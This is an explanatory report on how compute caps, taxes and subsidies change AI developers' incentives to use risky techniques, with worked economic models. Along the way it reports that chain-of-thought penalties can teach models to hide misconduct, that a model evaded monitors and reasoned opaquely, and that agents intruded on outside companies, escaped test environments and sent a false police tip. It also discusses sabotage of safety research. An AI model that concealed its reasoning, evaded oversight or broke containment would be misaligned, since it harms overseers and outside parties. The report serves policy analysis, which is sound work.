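# How payments and quotas affect whether AI developers use risky techniques

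## What developers are paid for, what can be limited, and which techniques are called risky

A risky technique is a method of building or running artificial intelligence (AI) that increases capability or saves money but raises the chance of serious harm. Whether a developer (a company or laboratory that trains AI models) uses one depends partly on what customers, investors and governments pay for and what regulators allow. A government can pay or fine a developer, and it can also set a quota, a permitted amount of something for one developer or for the whole industry. A compute cap is a quota on compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. Payments and quotas change how attractive risky techniques are, but not always in the direction their designers intended.

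A rule that limits only compute gives a developer no reason to prefer a model whose reasoning people can check. Suppose a developer may use a fixed amount of compute this year and has two designs for its next model. The readable design works through hard problems by writing out its intermediate steps in English, where an overseer can check them, but it is slow because it has to produce thousands of words before it answers. The opaque design keeps more of the intermediate work inside the model, as long lists of numbers that nobody knows how to read, and it answers sooner and on less hardware. If the opaque design needs half the compute for the same performance, the developer's allowance goes twice as far.

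OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made roughly this kind of choice in 2026 without a cap forcing it to. Part of the architecture of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, uses a method that needs less computing power per prompt and does some of the reasoning outside natural language, according to Kahn's (2026) Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …*. Kahn cites unnamed studies in which such designs match standard ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power, and adds that business customers had been complaining about their AI bills.

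### Training, running and internal deployment

Compute is counted in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. One of the two ways developers use compute is training, which produces the model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and the training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. A common rule of thumb for standard models is that pretraining takes six FLOP per model parameter for each token of text. Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

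Running a finished model, called inference, takes about two FLOP per parameter for every token the model reads or writes. This is tiny compared with the compute for a training run, but it recurs with every request. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token answer generates about fifty times as many tokens as one that answers immediately, and the developer's running costs rise accordingly. This added cost is the main commercial reason to want less written reasoning.

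Developers run models partly to serve customers, which earns revenue. The rest is internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own models inside the company, including models the public has never seen. Internal models can be well ahead of public ones. In November 2026, the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber relayed an Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI both held unreleased systems far more advanced than their products and were struggling to control them. Axios relied on unnamed sources, who also described discussions about keeping the most advanced future models for internal use only. A rule that applies only when a product goes on sale would not cover such models.

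### Four points at which a rule can act

A regulator can limit inputs, such as chips or FLOP. It can restrict techniques, for instance by forbidding a particular training method. It can limit outputs, meaning how capable the resulting models are or how much harm they could cause. Or it can change developers' rewards through subsidies, purchase contracts, taxes and fines.

Inputs, such as compute, are the easiest of these to count but the furthest from the harm. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, describes its compute quotas as quantitative and verifiable but acknowledges that the pace of AI progress is an imperfect proxy for risk. Limits on outputs target the harm more closely, but outputs are harder to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an output limit in November 2026, which the Hindustan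 Times described in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Laboratories would agree on a level of log-perplexity and go below it only after meeting a concrete safety goal. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a fixed sample it has not seen, so lower is better. On OpenAI's internal sample, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent milestone about 0.76. The newspaper notes that scores may not be comparable between companies that train on different data, and that the measure may miss gains made after pretraining.

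A company and its staff face different rewards and penalties. A developer earns revenue, raises investment and pays fines. An engineer or safety researcher there gets a salary, shares and perhaps a bonus or promotion, and can lose the job. A subsidy for careful training may add to the company's income without changing what its managers praise. Staff incentives can also change when the company's do not. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* sets out both accounts. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that raising safety concerns had nothing to do with their dismissal. The researchers dispute this and think they were dismissed because of their campaign to keep AI reasoning readable. Public evidence does not settle the dispute, but employees deciding whether to object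 to a technique will still take the dismissals into account.

### Why readable reasoning became a safety tool

Two of the techniques that researchers call risky affect the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to the working that a student jots down when solving a hard maths problem. A model can do only a limited amount of reasoning in one pass of computation, so it writes an intermediate result, reads it back in and continues from there. Developers adopted the method because it made models much more capable, with the side benefit that people could read the reasoning.

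*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) turned that side benefit into a position that much of the field shared. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several safety institutes. (Korbak and Balesni later joined OpenAI and were among the three it dismissed.) The paper gives two reasons why the notes can expose misconduct. On hard tasks, the model has to write some of its reasoning down, because in a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, a long enough sequence of dependent steps must pass through the written text at some point. On easier tasks, the model may still tend to write its reasoning down even though it doesn't have to. Monitoring is more robust when the model needs to write its reasoning down than when it only tends to, and the researchers acknowledged that nobody knew how much of the observed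 success came from each.

Baker and colleagues (2025), whose experiments Korbak and colleagues cite, found that models which exploit flaws in their tasks often write in their chain of thought that they are doing so. An automated monitor that reads the chain can therefore catch more than one that sees only the model's actions. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a later OpenAI study that introduced a broad set of monitorability tests, also found that reading the chain of thought works better than watching actions alone in practical settings. It found that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer chains typically made monitoring easier. Longer chains have a commercial drawback, however. In a summary of OpenAI's research, Inc. Russia reports that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger model with a short one, and is easier to oversee,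 but takes more computing power to run.

Developers therefore have to give something up to preserve monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability also depends on how developers happen to train. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, calls it a fragile capability that future development choices could easily destroy.

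### Penalising the chain of thought

When a model writes that it intends to cheat, the developer's obvious remedy is to train against its chain of thought. An automated reader scores the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, and the training penalizes the model whenever bad intentions appear. This improves the visible text at once and saves staff the work of finding out what in the task encouraged cheating and fixing it. The AI Futures Project accordingly lists "not training against chain-of-thought" among the safer and more expensive options. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much developers save by training against it.

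In ordinary reinforcement learning, the grader scores only the answer, so the model has no incentive to make its reasoning look good. This is why the reasoning is informative. If the grader also penalises misconduct in the reasoning, the model can raise its score either by stopping the misconduct or by no longer mentioning it. In the second case, the misconduct continues and the developer loses the warning. Korbak and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues for the danger that such training makes the chain of thought a less faithful record of how a model reaches its decisions.

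They also describe weaker forms of the same pressure that a developer can apply unintentionally. The same parameters usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give pleasing answers may also change its reasoning. If a developer repeatedly uses the chain of thought to find and fix flawed tasks, the process may select for models whose reasoning reveals the least. Showing the chain of thought to the public could also add pressure, since the company would then have legal and reputational reasons to make it look harmless.

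Experiments show that training on a model's chain of thought can make it less monitorable, but does not always do so. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes models trained with different pairs of rewards, one for the reasoning and one for the result, on inserting hidden flaws into code and tracking coin flips. A theory-based classification of the reward pairs predicted how monitorable the models became. When the text that scores well also helps the model reach a correct answer, training on it reinforces useful and transparent reasoning. The damage may also be partly reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) took three models whose chains of thought had become less informative, one of them through training against a monitor. They added a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, and monitorability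 improved in all three models.

A regulator cannot tell from either result how much of this pressure a leading model can take before its reasoning becomes untrustworthy, and Korbak and colleagues listed that as an open question. They also thought it plausible, though far from clear, that some supervision of reasoning could make models substantially safer, so a flat ban might rule out something useful. The case against penalising expressions of bad intent is much stronger than the case against every reward that involves the chain of thought.

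### Reasoning in a form that people cannot read

A standard transformer passes information up through a stack of layers, perhaps a hundred, and emits one token at the top. To reason for longer, it must add that token to its text and run through the layers again. In a looped transformer, also called recurrent depth, the output of some layers goes back into earlier layers, so the model can do more processing before it writes anything. The loop carries a vector, which is a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers call reasoning in this form "neuralese". Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that neuralese is attractive because text can carry only limited information, and a model that has to put each intermediate result into words loses time and detail.

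Kahn cites unnamed studies that put the saving at 50 to 90 percent of computing power. In Understanding AI's example, a model that runs 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers. It needs less memory but performs about as many operations per token, so the gain comes more from memory, and from any written reasoning the model can now skip, than from arithmetic per token. A cap on FLOP would therefore affect this design differently from a cap on chips. The 50 to 90 percent range is best read as a claim about favourable cases. Kahn adds that developers also benefit because hidden reasoning makes a model harder to distil, meaning that rivals can less easily copy it by training their own models on its outputs.

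Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that models that reason in such internal vectors might not need to put any of their reasoning into words, and would lose the safety advantage of the chain of thought.

Astra was the first large test, and OpenAI published the unfavourable result itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that monitorability had decreased relative to Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. It could sometimes evade the monitors when testers instructed it to. The accompanying system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease". An independent test cited by Understanding AI found that Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task with no chain of thought were 8.6 times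 those of the next best model.

OpenAI says in its defence that the findings come largely from adversarial tests, in which people told the model to evade, and that it saw no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking text. It also considers Astra better behaved overall, because in a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But if the monitors that raise the flags read the chain of thought, a model that reveals less there would draw fewer flags even if its behaviour were unchanged. The overview does not separate this explanation from better behaviour.

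Pachocki also argued that the looping was modest, writing that the depth of Astra's computation before each token "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a 2023 model that could do little in a single step. He expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a later study by Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, partly supports him. Better pretraining improved models' ability to reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over what they wrote. But some changes of architecture also improved unwritten reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but still conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they scale. In separate trials, according to Inc. Russia's summary,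 models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at getting past monitors.

The decline is well documented and has more than one cause, but it is unknown how much of it comes from looping and would disappear if a rule forbade looping. The trend has continued. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer model is better at evading such monitoring in some tests. Several critics Kahn interviewed worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

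### Using the newest models for automated AI R&D

Automated AI R&D is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. In practice, a developer gives its best internal model a research task. The model writes the code, launches experiments and reads the results, and staff check as much of this as they have time for. This saves skilled labour and calendar time, and it can also save compute if the models find more efficient algorithms. Pachocki said in the same November essay on perplexity that AI had already made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's 2026 models.

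A report to policymakers by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, collects many measurements that support the claim that this work is advancing. Anthropic's models beat people on a timed task to speed up a model's training. On an open problem in AI safety, they achieved a 97 percent improvement, while two human researchers given a similar amount of time, five to seven days, achieved 23 percent. These are Anthropic's own figures, and two researchers are a very small comparison group. OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

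It is less clear whether any of this has sped up AI progress as a whole. The Institute for Progress compares Anthropic's benchmarks, which show a new, steeper trend, with those of the research group Epoch AI, which showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

The case that these techniques are hazardous rests more on argument than on observation, because researchers have partly measured AI's ability to automate research but could not have measured the catastrophe that might follow. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare defences against new capabilities in hacking or biology. People supervise a smaller share of the work, and the gap between what a company has and what the public knows about can widen. The AI Futures Project is most concerned about sabotage by a sufficiently capable model with the wrong goals, which could tamper with safety research or train its successor to share those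 goals. The newest model is the most likely to have that ability and the one its developers have studied least, so the group would restrict research use to models that finished training some months earlier. The Institute for Progress judges such risks hard to evaluate on existing evidence but plausible, which seems fair.

The technique also differs from the other three because the useful activity is nearly the same as the hazardous one. A developer can stop penalising the chain of thought and still have a product to sell, but it expects to fall behind if it stops using its best models for research while its rivals continue.

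### Training tool-using agents with weak containment

An agent is a model that uses software tools to run programs, open web pages and send requests to other computers. Developers train agents with reinforcement learning over a great many attempts at long tasks. Containment is everything that keeps an agent from accessing systems without permission during those attempts, including isolated networks, restricted credentials and monitors that can halt a run.

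Weak containment saves effort at each of these points. Engineers don't have to build closed copies of the services an agent practises on, experiments start sooner, and monitoring uses less compute. OpenAI writes in its overview of Astra that monitoring all tool use in the public version came at "significant compute cost", but it gives no number.

The danger arises because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, and an unauthorised method may raise it just as effectively as an authorised one. Training also rewards persistence, and a persistent agent that can get out of its test environment can harm people who have nothing to do with the experiment.

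In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes an effort over several days to gain unauthorised access to computer systems belonging to Hugging Face and OpenAI. Later reports said that OpenAI agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May, that agents at Anthropic had run commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and that Google's Gemini had broken out of a third party's testing environment and hacked several companies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California later sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that the state's attorney general counted the Hugging Face attack among them.

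The evidence on this technique includes real intrusions at companies, unlike the evidence on the other three. These incidents show that containment at several leading developers was inadequate. But nobody has published how many comparable runs stayed inside their limits, so a regulator cannot work out how often containment fails or use the incidents to estimate how much risk a given improvement in isolation would remove.

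Readable reasoning also mattered in the Hugging Face case. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could piece together what had happened. Hashim reports a common view that better monitoring of those chains during the attack could have stopped it much sooner. A developer with weak containment that also adopts opaque reasoning has neither a strong barrier to such an attack nor a readable record of it.

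OpenAI's response gives a rough idea of the work and delay that stronger containment involves. The company introduced stricter isolation, monitoring of everything its agents do, and an alignment test that a model must pass before anyone in the company may use it. It had paused its large frontier RL run, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* dates the restart to 28 August, after the new requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental training runs were still on hold then.

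## Working out how a rule changes the developer's choice

A developer adopts a risky technique when its private gain exceeds the extra expected loss that the developer itself bears:

profit with the risky technique − profit with the safe one > extra expected loss to the developer

The two profits exclude losses from accidents because the right-hand side includes them. The expected loss from an accident is its probability multiplied by its cost. If a technique raises the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and the accident would cost the developer €10 billion, the extra expected loss is €300 million.

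This test leaves out harm to other people. If the accident would also cost everyone else €90 billion, society's expected loss rises by €2.7 billion, but the developer's choice stays the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as an ordinary market failure, in which the cost of developing a product is not its full cost to society. The developer's own loss is also capped, because a company cannot lose more than it has. If the company in this example were worth only €5 billion, it would count an expected loss of €150 million instead of €300 million. The cap matters for the worst accidents. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports, citing a Wall Street Journal account of the company's stock-market filing, that the damages from a catastrophe could be too large for Anthropic to insure. An uninsured developer pays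 for a moderately large accident itself, but if the damages bankrupt it, the victims bear the rest. Fines and liability can raise the part that the developer bears.

To judge a proposed rule, a regulator has to apply the test once without the rule and once with it, assuming each time that the developer chooses the amount of compute that is best for it. Knowing only that the rule makes the developer smaller, or its compute more expensive, isn't enough to predict which technique it will use.

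### One cap with opposite effects

All the sums in this example are invented and in millions of euros. A developer buys K units of compute at 10 a unit. The safe technique gives it K units of effective compute, meaning compute measured by what it achieves. The risky technique gives it 1.44K units but raises its expected loss by 300. The regulator is considering a cap of 25 units.

The first case is a smooth reward, where every improvement earns a bit more. Revenue is 200 times the square root of effective compute. Without a cap, the safe developer buys 100 units, because beyond that point another unit brings in less than the 10 it costs. It earns 2,000, spends 1,000 and keeps 1,000. With the risky technique, it buys 144 units, earns 2,880, spends 1,440 and keeps 1,440. The gain of 440 is more than 300, so the developer adopts the risky technique. Under the cap, it buys 25 units either way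 and spends 250. Revenue is 1,000 with the safe technique and 1,200 with the risky one, so the gain is only 200 and the developer stays with the safe technique. The risky technique adds 20 percent to revenue at any given amount of compute, so it adds less when the cap reduces revenue.

In the next case, only the reward changes. A customer pays 1,000 if effective compute reaches 30 and nothing if it falls short. Without a cap, a developer using the safe technique buys 30 units and keeps 700. The risky technique reaches the threshold with about 20.8 units and leaves about 792. The gain of about 92 is less than the expected loss of 300, so the developer chooses the safe technique. Under the cap, the safe technique cannot reach 30, so the developer must either give up the contract and earn nothing or use the risky technique. The cap therefore leads it to choose the risky technique, which leaves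 about 492 after the expected loss.

| Reward | Cap | Profit, safe technique | Profit, risky technique | Gain | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | None | 1,000 | 1,440 | 440 | Yes |
| Smooth | 25 units | 750 | 950 | 200 | No |
| Threshold | None | 700 | about 792 | about 92 | No |
| Threshold | 25 units | 0 | about 792 | about 792 | Yes |

The effect of a cap depends on its level. With the smooth reward, the gain falls below 300 only if the cap is under about 56 units. A cap of 80 would shrink the developer without stopping it from using the risky technique. With the threshold reward, the perverse effect appears only for caps between about 21 and 30 units. Above 30, the developer can qualify without the risky technique, and below 21 it can't qualify even with it. Tightening the cap from 35 to 25 would therefore create the problem. Tightening it further to 20 would remove the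 problem, but the product would be lost too.

Whether the cap deters the developer depends heavily on two invented numbers, the efficiency factor of 1.44 and the fixed loss of 300. A factor of 1.44 means that the risky technique saves about 31 percent of the compute, well below the 50 to 90 percent that Kahn reports for looped designs, citing unnamed studies. With a factor of 2, the bottom of that range, the gain under a smooth reward and a cap of 25 would be about 414, which exceeds the loss, so the cap would no longer deter anyone. The fixed loss is also a simplification. If the loss were instead proportional to effective compute, and were 300 for the uncapped risky developer, it would be only about 52 under the cap, because the system would be about a sixth of the size. The gain of 200 would then exceed the loss, so the cap would reduce the expected harm but the developer would still choose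 the risky technique.

### When compute becomes dearer

A tax on compute can also make a developer either more or less likely to use a risky technique. Suppose a developer has promised its customers a fixed amount of service, which needs 72 units of effective compute. Its revenue is the same whichever technique it uses, so it only wants to minimize its costs. The safe technique needs 72 units and the risky one needs 50, a saving of 22 units. At a price of 10 per unit, the risky technique saves 220, which is less than the expected loss of 300. If a tax raises the price to 15, it saves 330, and the developer adopts it.

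The same tax would lead the developer with the smooth reward to stop using the risky technique, though it would lead a company with a fixed target to start. With a smooth reward, sales can shrink, so the business gets smaller when compute costs more, with or without the technique. The gain from the technique falls from 440 to about 293, just under the expected loss.

A price and a cap can also have different effects when they look equivalent. If compute cost 20 per unit, the safe developer with a smooth reward would buy 25 units, the same number as under the cap. But the developer with the threshold reward could still buy its 30 units, pay 600 and keep 400. The risky technique would leave it with 583, and the gain of 183 is too small to make it switch. At the high price it can still win the contract safely, which the cap makes impossible.

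### Which kind of reward AI developers face

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published more about its finances than most of its rivals, and its accounts suggest a mixture. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, against $2.4 billion spent on serving paying customers. The company told investors that demand for its models consistently exceeds its available compute. Each extra unit of serving capacity therefore brings in some revenue, much as in the smooth case.

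However, serving those customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66 percent went to training, research and internal use, and Anthropic recovers that money only if the resulting models are good enough to sell. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which draws on Reuters' reading of an earlier draft of the filing, Anthropic considers a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases necessary to remain competitive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the final version as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research. A company raising money has reasons to present heavy spending as unavoidable, but investors and rivals will also act on the belief that it is. Research spending looks closer to the threshold case than serving does, so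 a cap on research compute is more likely to push a developer towards risky techniques than an equally severe cap on serving.

In a race, the threshold a developer must reach depends on its rivals. Armstrong and colleagues (2016) modelled AI development this way, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model. Each firm gets a score, the highest score wins the prize, and cutting safety raises a firm's chance of winning. One firm's cuts encourage others to cut too, which produces a race to the bottom. A cap on a single firm works like the cap in the threshold example, because that firm now falls short of a threshold its rivals can still reach. A cap on every firm also lowers the threshold, so safe developers can still compete. The temptation to use risky techniques remains, though, because a technique that gets more out of each unit is one of the few ways left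 for equally capped firms to get ahead.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to show how much developers' choices depend on how strongly a prize rewards arriving early. Three developers each decide what share of their compute to use for capability research. Faster research gets a developer to a very advanced AI system sooner but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out the stakes of all three. One developer wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning it. In the baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, each developer uses half its compute for research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Halving the sensitivity of the odds to arrival dates cuts the research share to 8 percent and the probability of catastrophe to 49 percent.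 Doubling the sensitivity from the baseline raises the research share to 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the probability of catastrophe to 81 percent.

Gan's version of the adoption test calculates how large a cut in cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) would persuade a developer to accept one more month of delay. Under a common rule that serves the developers' joint interest, a cut of 0.25 percentage points is enough. Developers who choose separately, with a prize that doesn't depend on arrival dates, need 0.75 points, because each counts only its own third of the hazard. When they also race for the prize, they need 8.3 points. But Gan chose the sensitivity of the race so that developers would spend half their compute on research, so the result cannot show that real developers race for this reason. The race's share of the danger also depends on the assumed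 catastrophe probability at full speed. Averaged over the two orders in which the race and the uncounted hazard can be removed, the race accounts for 65 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule if the full-speed probability is 75 percent, and 44 percent if it is 25 percent.

Some behavioural evidence also comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which participants played a stylised race where an unsafe option let them move faster and possibly catch up. Those who were behind were more inclined to choose it, and participants also reacted to their opponent's last move. This fits the idea that a developer will accept risks when behind a rival that it would refuse when ahead. People playing a game don't have boards, lawyers or billions in revenue to protect, so a regulator can infer little about companies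 from the size of the effect.

### Compute prices and safety in a race

In the worked example, one developer chooses between two techniques. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competing developers and examines how changing the price of compute for all of them, or for one, affects safety.

Each developer buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance and safety. The amount spent on performance, Xp, and the amount spent on safety, Xs, produce

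performance p = B × Xp^β

safety s = A × Xs^α ÷ p^θ

B and A measure how productive the developer is at performance and safety, and the exponents β and α measure how quickly each grows with compute. With an exponent of 0.5, four times the compute gives twice the result. The exponent θ (theta) measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. When θ is positive, the developer needs more safety compute to keep safety at the same level as performance rises, and a larger θ increases the amount needed. A negative θ would mean that more capable systems are easier to make safe.

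A developer's chance of winning the race is its performance divided by everyone's total performance. Safety is expressed as odds, so s = 9 means nine chances in ten that this developer causes no disaster. In the main version, any developer can cause one, and the chance of a safe outcome, σ (sigma), is the product of the individual chances. In the other version, only the winner can. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster, and after a disaster nobody gets the prize and each developer bears a cost d. With q as the chance of winning, a developer in the main version maximises

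σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xp + Xs)

The equations have no simple solution, so Jensen and colleagues computed the equilibria, the points at which no developer gains by changing its own plan. They accepted a claim if it held at every combination of parameters they tested, and describe the claims as robust observations, not mathematical proofs.

For identical developers, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. (The paper's introduction reverses this condition, but the algebra and the graphs support the version given here.) This is because a developer that multiplies both kinds of spending by c also multiplies its safety odds by c^(α − θβ). With both α and β at 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. At θ = 2, four times as much compute, split in the same proportions, halves the safety odds. Odds of 9 to 1 become 4.5 to 1, and the chance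 of avoiding a disaster drops from 90 to about 82 percent, so a tax on compute improves safety. At θ = 0.5, the same expansion improves the odds by about 41 percent, so a tax on compute reduces safety.

Subsidising one developer can reduce or increase safety, depending on the size of the subsidy. Unless θ is low, a modest discount reduces safety, for much the same reason that cheap compute does in general. A very large discount increases safety, and the chance of a safe outcome approaches certainty as the favoured developer's price approaches zero. That developer's rivals can no longer compete in practice, so it has little to gain from more performance and can afford a great deal of safety.

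The effect of moderate subsidies also depends on who gets them. Jensen and colleagues compared two developers, one with twice the other's productivity B, and let the subsidised one pay half price. When the trade-off was fairly strong, it was best to subsidise the more productive developer, because widening its lead reduced the pressure on it to cut corners. When the trade-off was even stronger, it was best to give no subsidy. When the trade-off was weak and every developer could cause a disaster, subsidising the more productive developer was worse than subsidising its competitor, because the competitor would fall further behind and cut its own safety spending to keep up.

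### Why helping the more careful developer can backfire

A government could direct cheap compute to the developer that takes safety more seriously. Jensen and colleagues find that this often fails when the difference between the developers is moderate.

In the model, one way a developer can be more careful is to regard a disaster as worse, which means having a higher d. If the more careful developer gets a subsidy, it becomes a stronger competitor, and the less careful one responds by moving compute from safety to performance. The careful developer spends some of its savings on safety, but that may not make up for its rival's cuts, particularly where either of them can cause the disaster. If the less careful developer gets the subsidy, its lead gives it room to spend more on safety. The careful developer falls behind, but it is less willing to give up safety to catch up. In one of the paper's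 illustrations, where one developer's d is twice the other's, subsidising the less careful developer gives the safer result at every strength of the trade-off.

A developer may also be careful because it believes safety is hard to achieve. In this case, the intuitive policy of subsidising the more careful developer works if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster and the two developers' beliefs differ enough. A developer that thinks safety is trivially easy will spend almost nothing on it however much cheap compute it receives, so the subsidy should go to its competitor. When their beliefs are closer, subsidising the more confident developer can be safer.

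In other cases, subsidizing the careful developer works better, so this result isn't a general reason to fund careless companies. Which case applies depends on A, B, α, β, θ and the starting price, and a ministry can't look up any of these. In either case, a subsidy changes the conduct of the developers who don't receive it. In the adoption test, a payment that improves one company's performance can change the level its rivals must reach and so raise their private gain from risky techniques.

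### How well the assumptions fit in 2026

The assumption that developers divide one pool of compute between competing uses fits Anthropic well. Its filing, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". The Indian Express reports that safety research there competes with model development for compute, money and skilled people. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now includes figures on how the company allocates compute. About 6 percent of AI research compute went to safety in a sample week in July, according to Soni's Reuters report on those figures, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic expects its measurements to shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace.

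Jensen and colleagues' assumption that compute spent on safety adds nothing to performance fits less well. Anthropic counted work that served both equally as capability work, so the 6 percent is a conservative figure, and another company could reasonably count differently. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), notes that regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, and that legitimate safety research can advance capability. In Gan's calculations, if safety work does not affect capability, a regulator who fixes the split of compute before knowing how safety research works adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, compared with an informed choice among the same rules. If safety work might also advance capability, the maximum is 5.9 points.

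They also assume that developers can buy as much compute as they like at the going price and adjust at once, which is not true in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and cannot meet demand with what it has. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, puts the company's cloud commitments at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. A tax on new purchases would therefore take a year or more to change how much compute such a developer runs. A cap on use would take effect immediately, but the developer would still owe money for the capacity it could not use. That would give it a further reason to want a technique that earns more from each permitted unit of compute.

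The fixed prize is a worse match, because Anthropic's revenue rises with use whether or not it is ahead of everyone else. Jensen and colleagues warn that their result about a very large subsidy is not strictly true if performance has value in itself. A developer with almost free compute and no serious rival could still win customers by becoming more capable. The model also keeps the number of developers constant, although a subsidy large enough to make the others uncompetitive would presumably drive some of them out. The result about a very large subsidy is therefore the least safe of the paper's results to use as a guide to policy.

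In Jensen and colleagues' static game, developers choose once, at the same time, and know each other's abilities and beliefs. Real developers watch each other for years and keep some models to themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can speed up or pause at any time, and the danger starts when the leader's capability passes a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. Both firms race if the danger is low, and both hold back without regulation if it is high, because a disaster would end their own profits. In between, either outcome can sustain itself, so the same rule could be followed by racing or by restraint, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time before deploying them, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can react. The static game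 can represent neither effect. However, development has no direct cost in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a compute tax.

The price result depends on whether θ is above or below α/β, which nobody has tested. Jensen and colleagues point to research from 2022 in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew. That research measured the number of parameters rather than compute, and harmlessness in conversation is very different from avoiding the disasters in the model. OpenAI's finding that its models will become harder to monitor as they scale suggests that θ is above zero for at least one kind of safety, but doesn't show how large it is. To estimate the exponents, someone would have to build systems at several levels of performance, vary the compute used to make each one safe, and measure the results on a scale that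 stays comparable as the systems get stronger.

Even with good estimates, this model doesn't cover a developer's choice of technique. Jensen and colleagues let developers choose how much to spend on safety but hold A and B fixed, whereas adopting a risky technique raises B and lowers A. A regulator can use the paper to predict whether cheaper compute will raise or lower safety spending. To predict whether a developer will give up readable reasoning or strong containment, the regulator would still need the adoption test, with real figures for the saving and the loss.

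## Capping compute, and what developers use instead

The practical case for capping compute is that developers cannot easily hide large amounts of it. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base a draft treaty on this argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to postpone AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, for decades if necessary.

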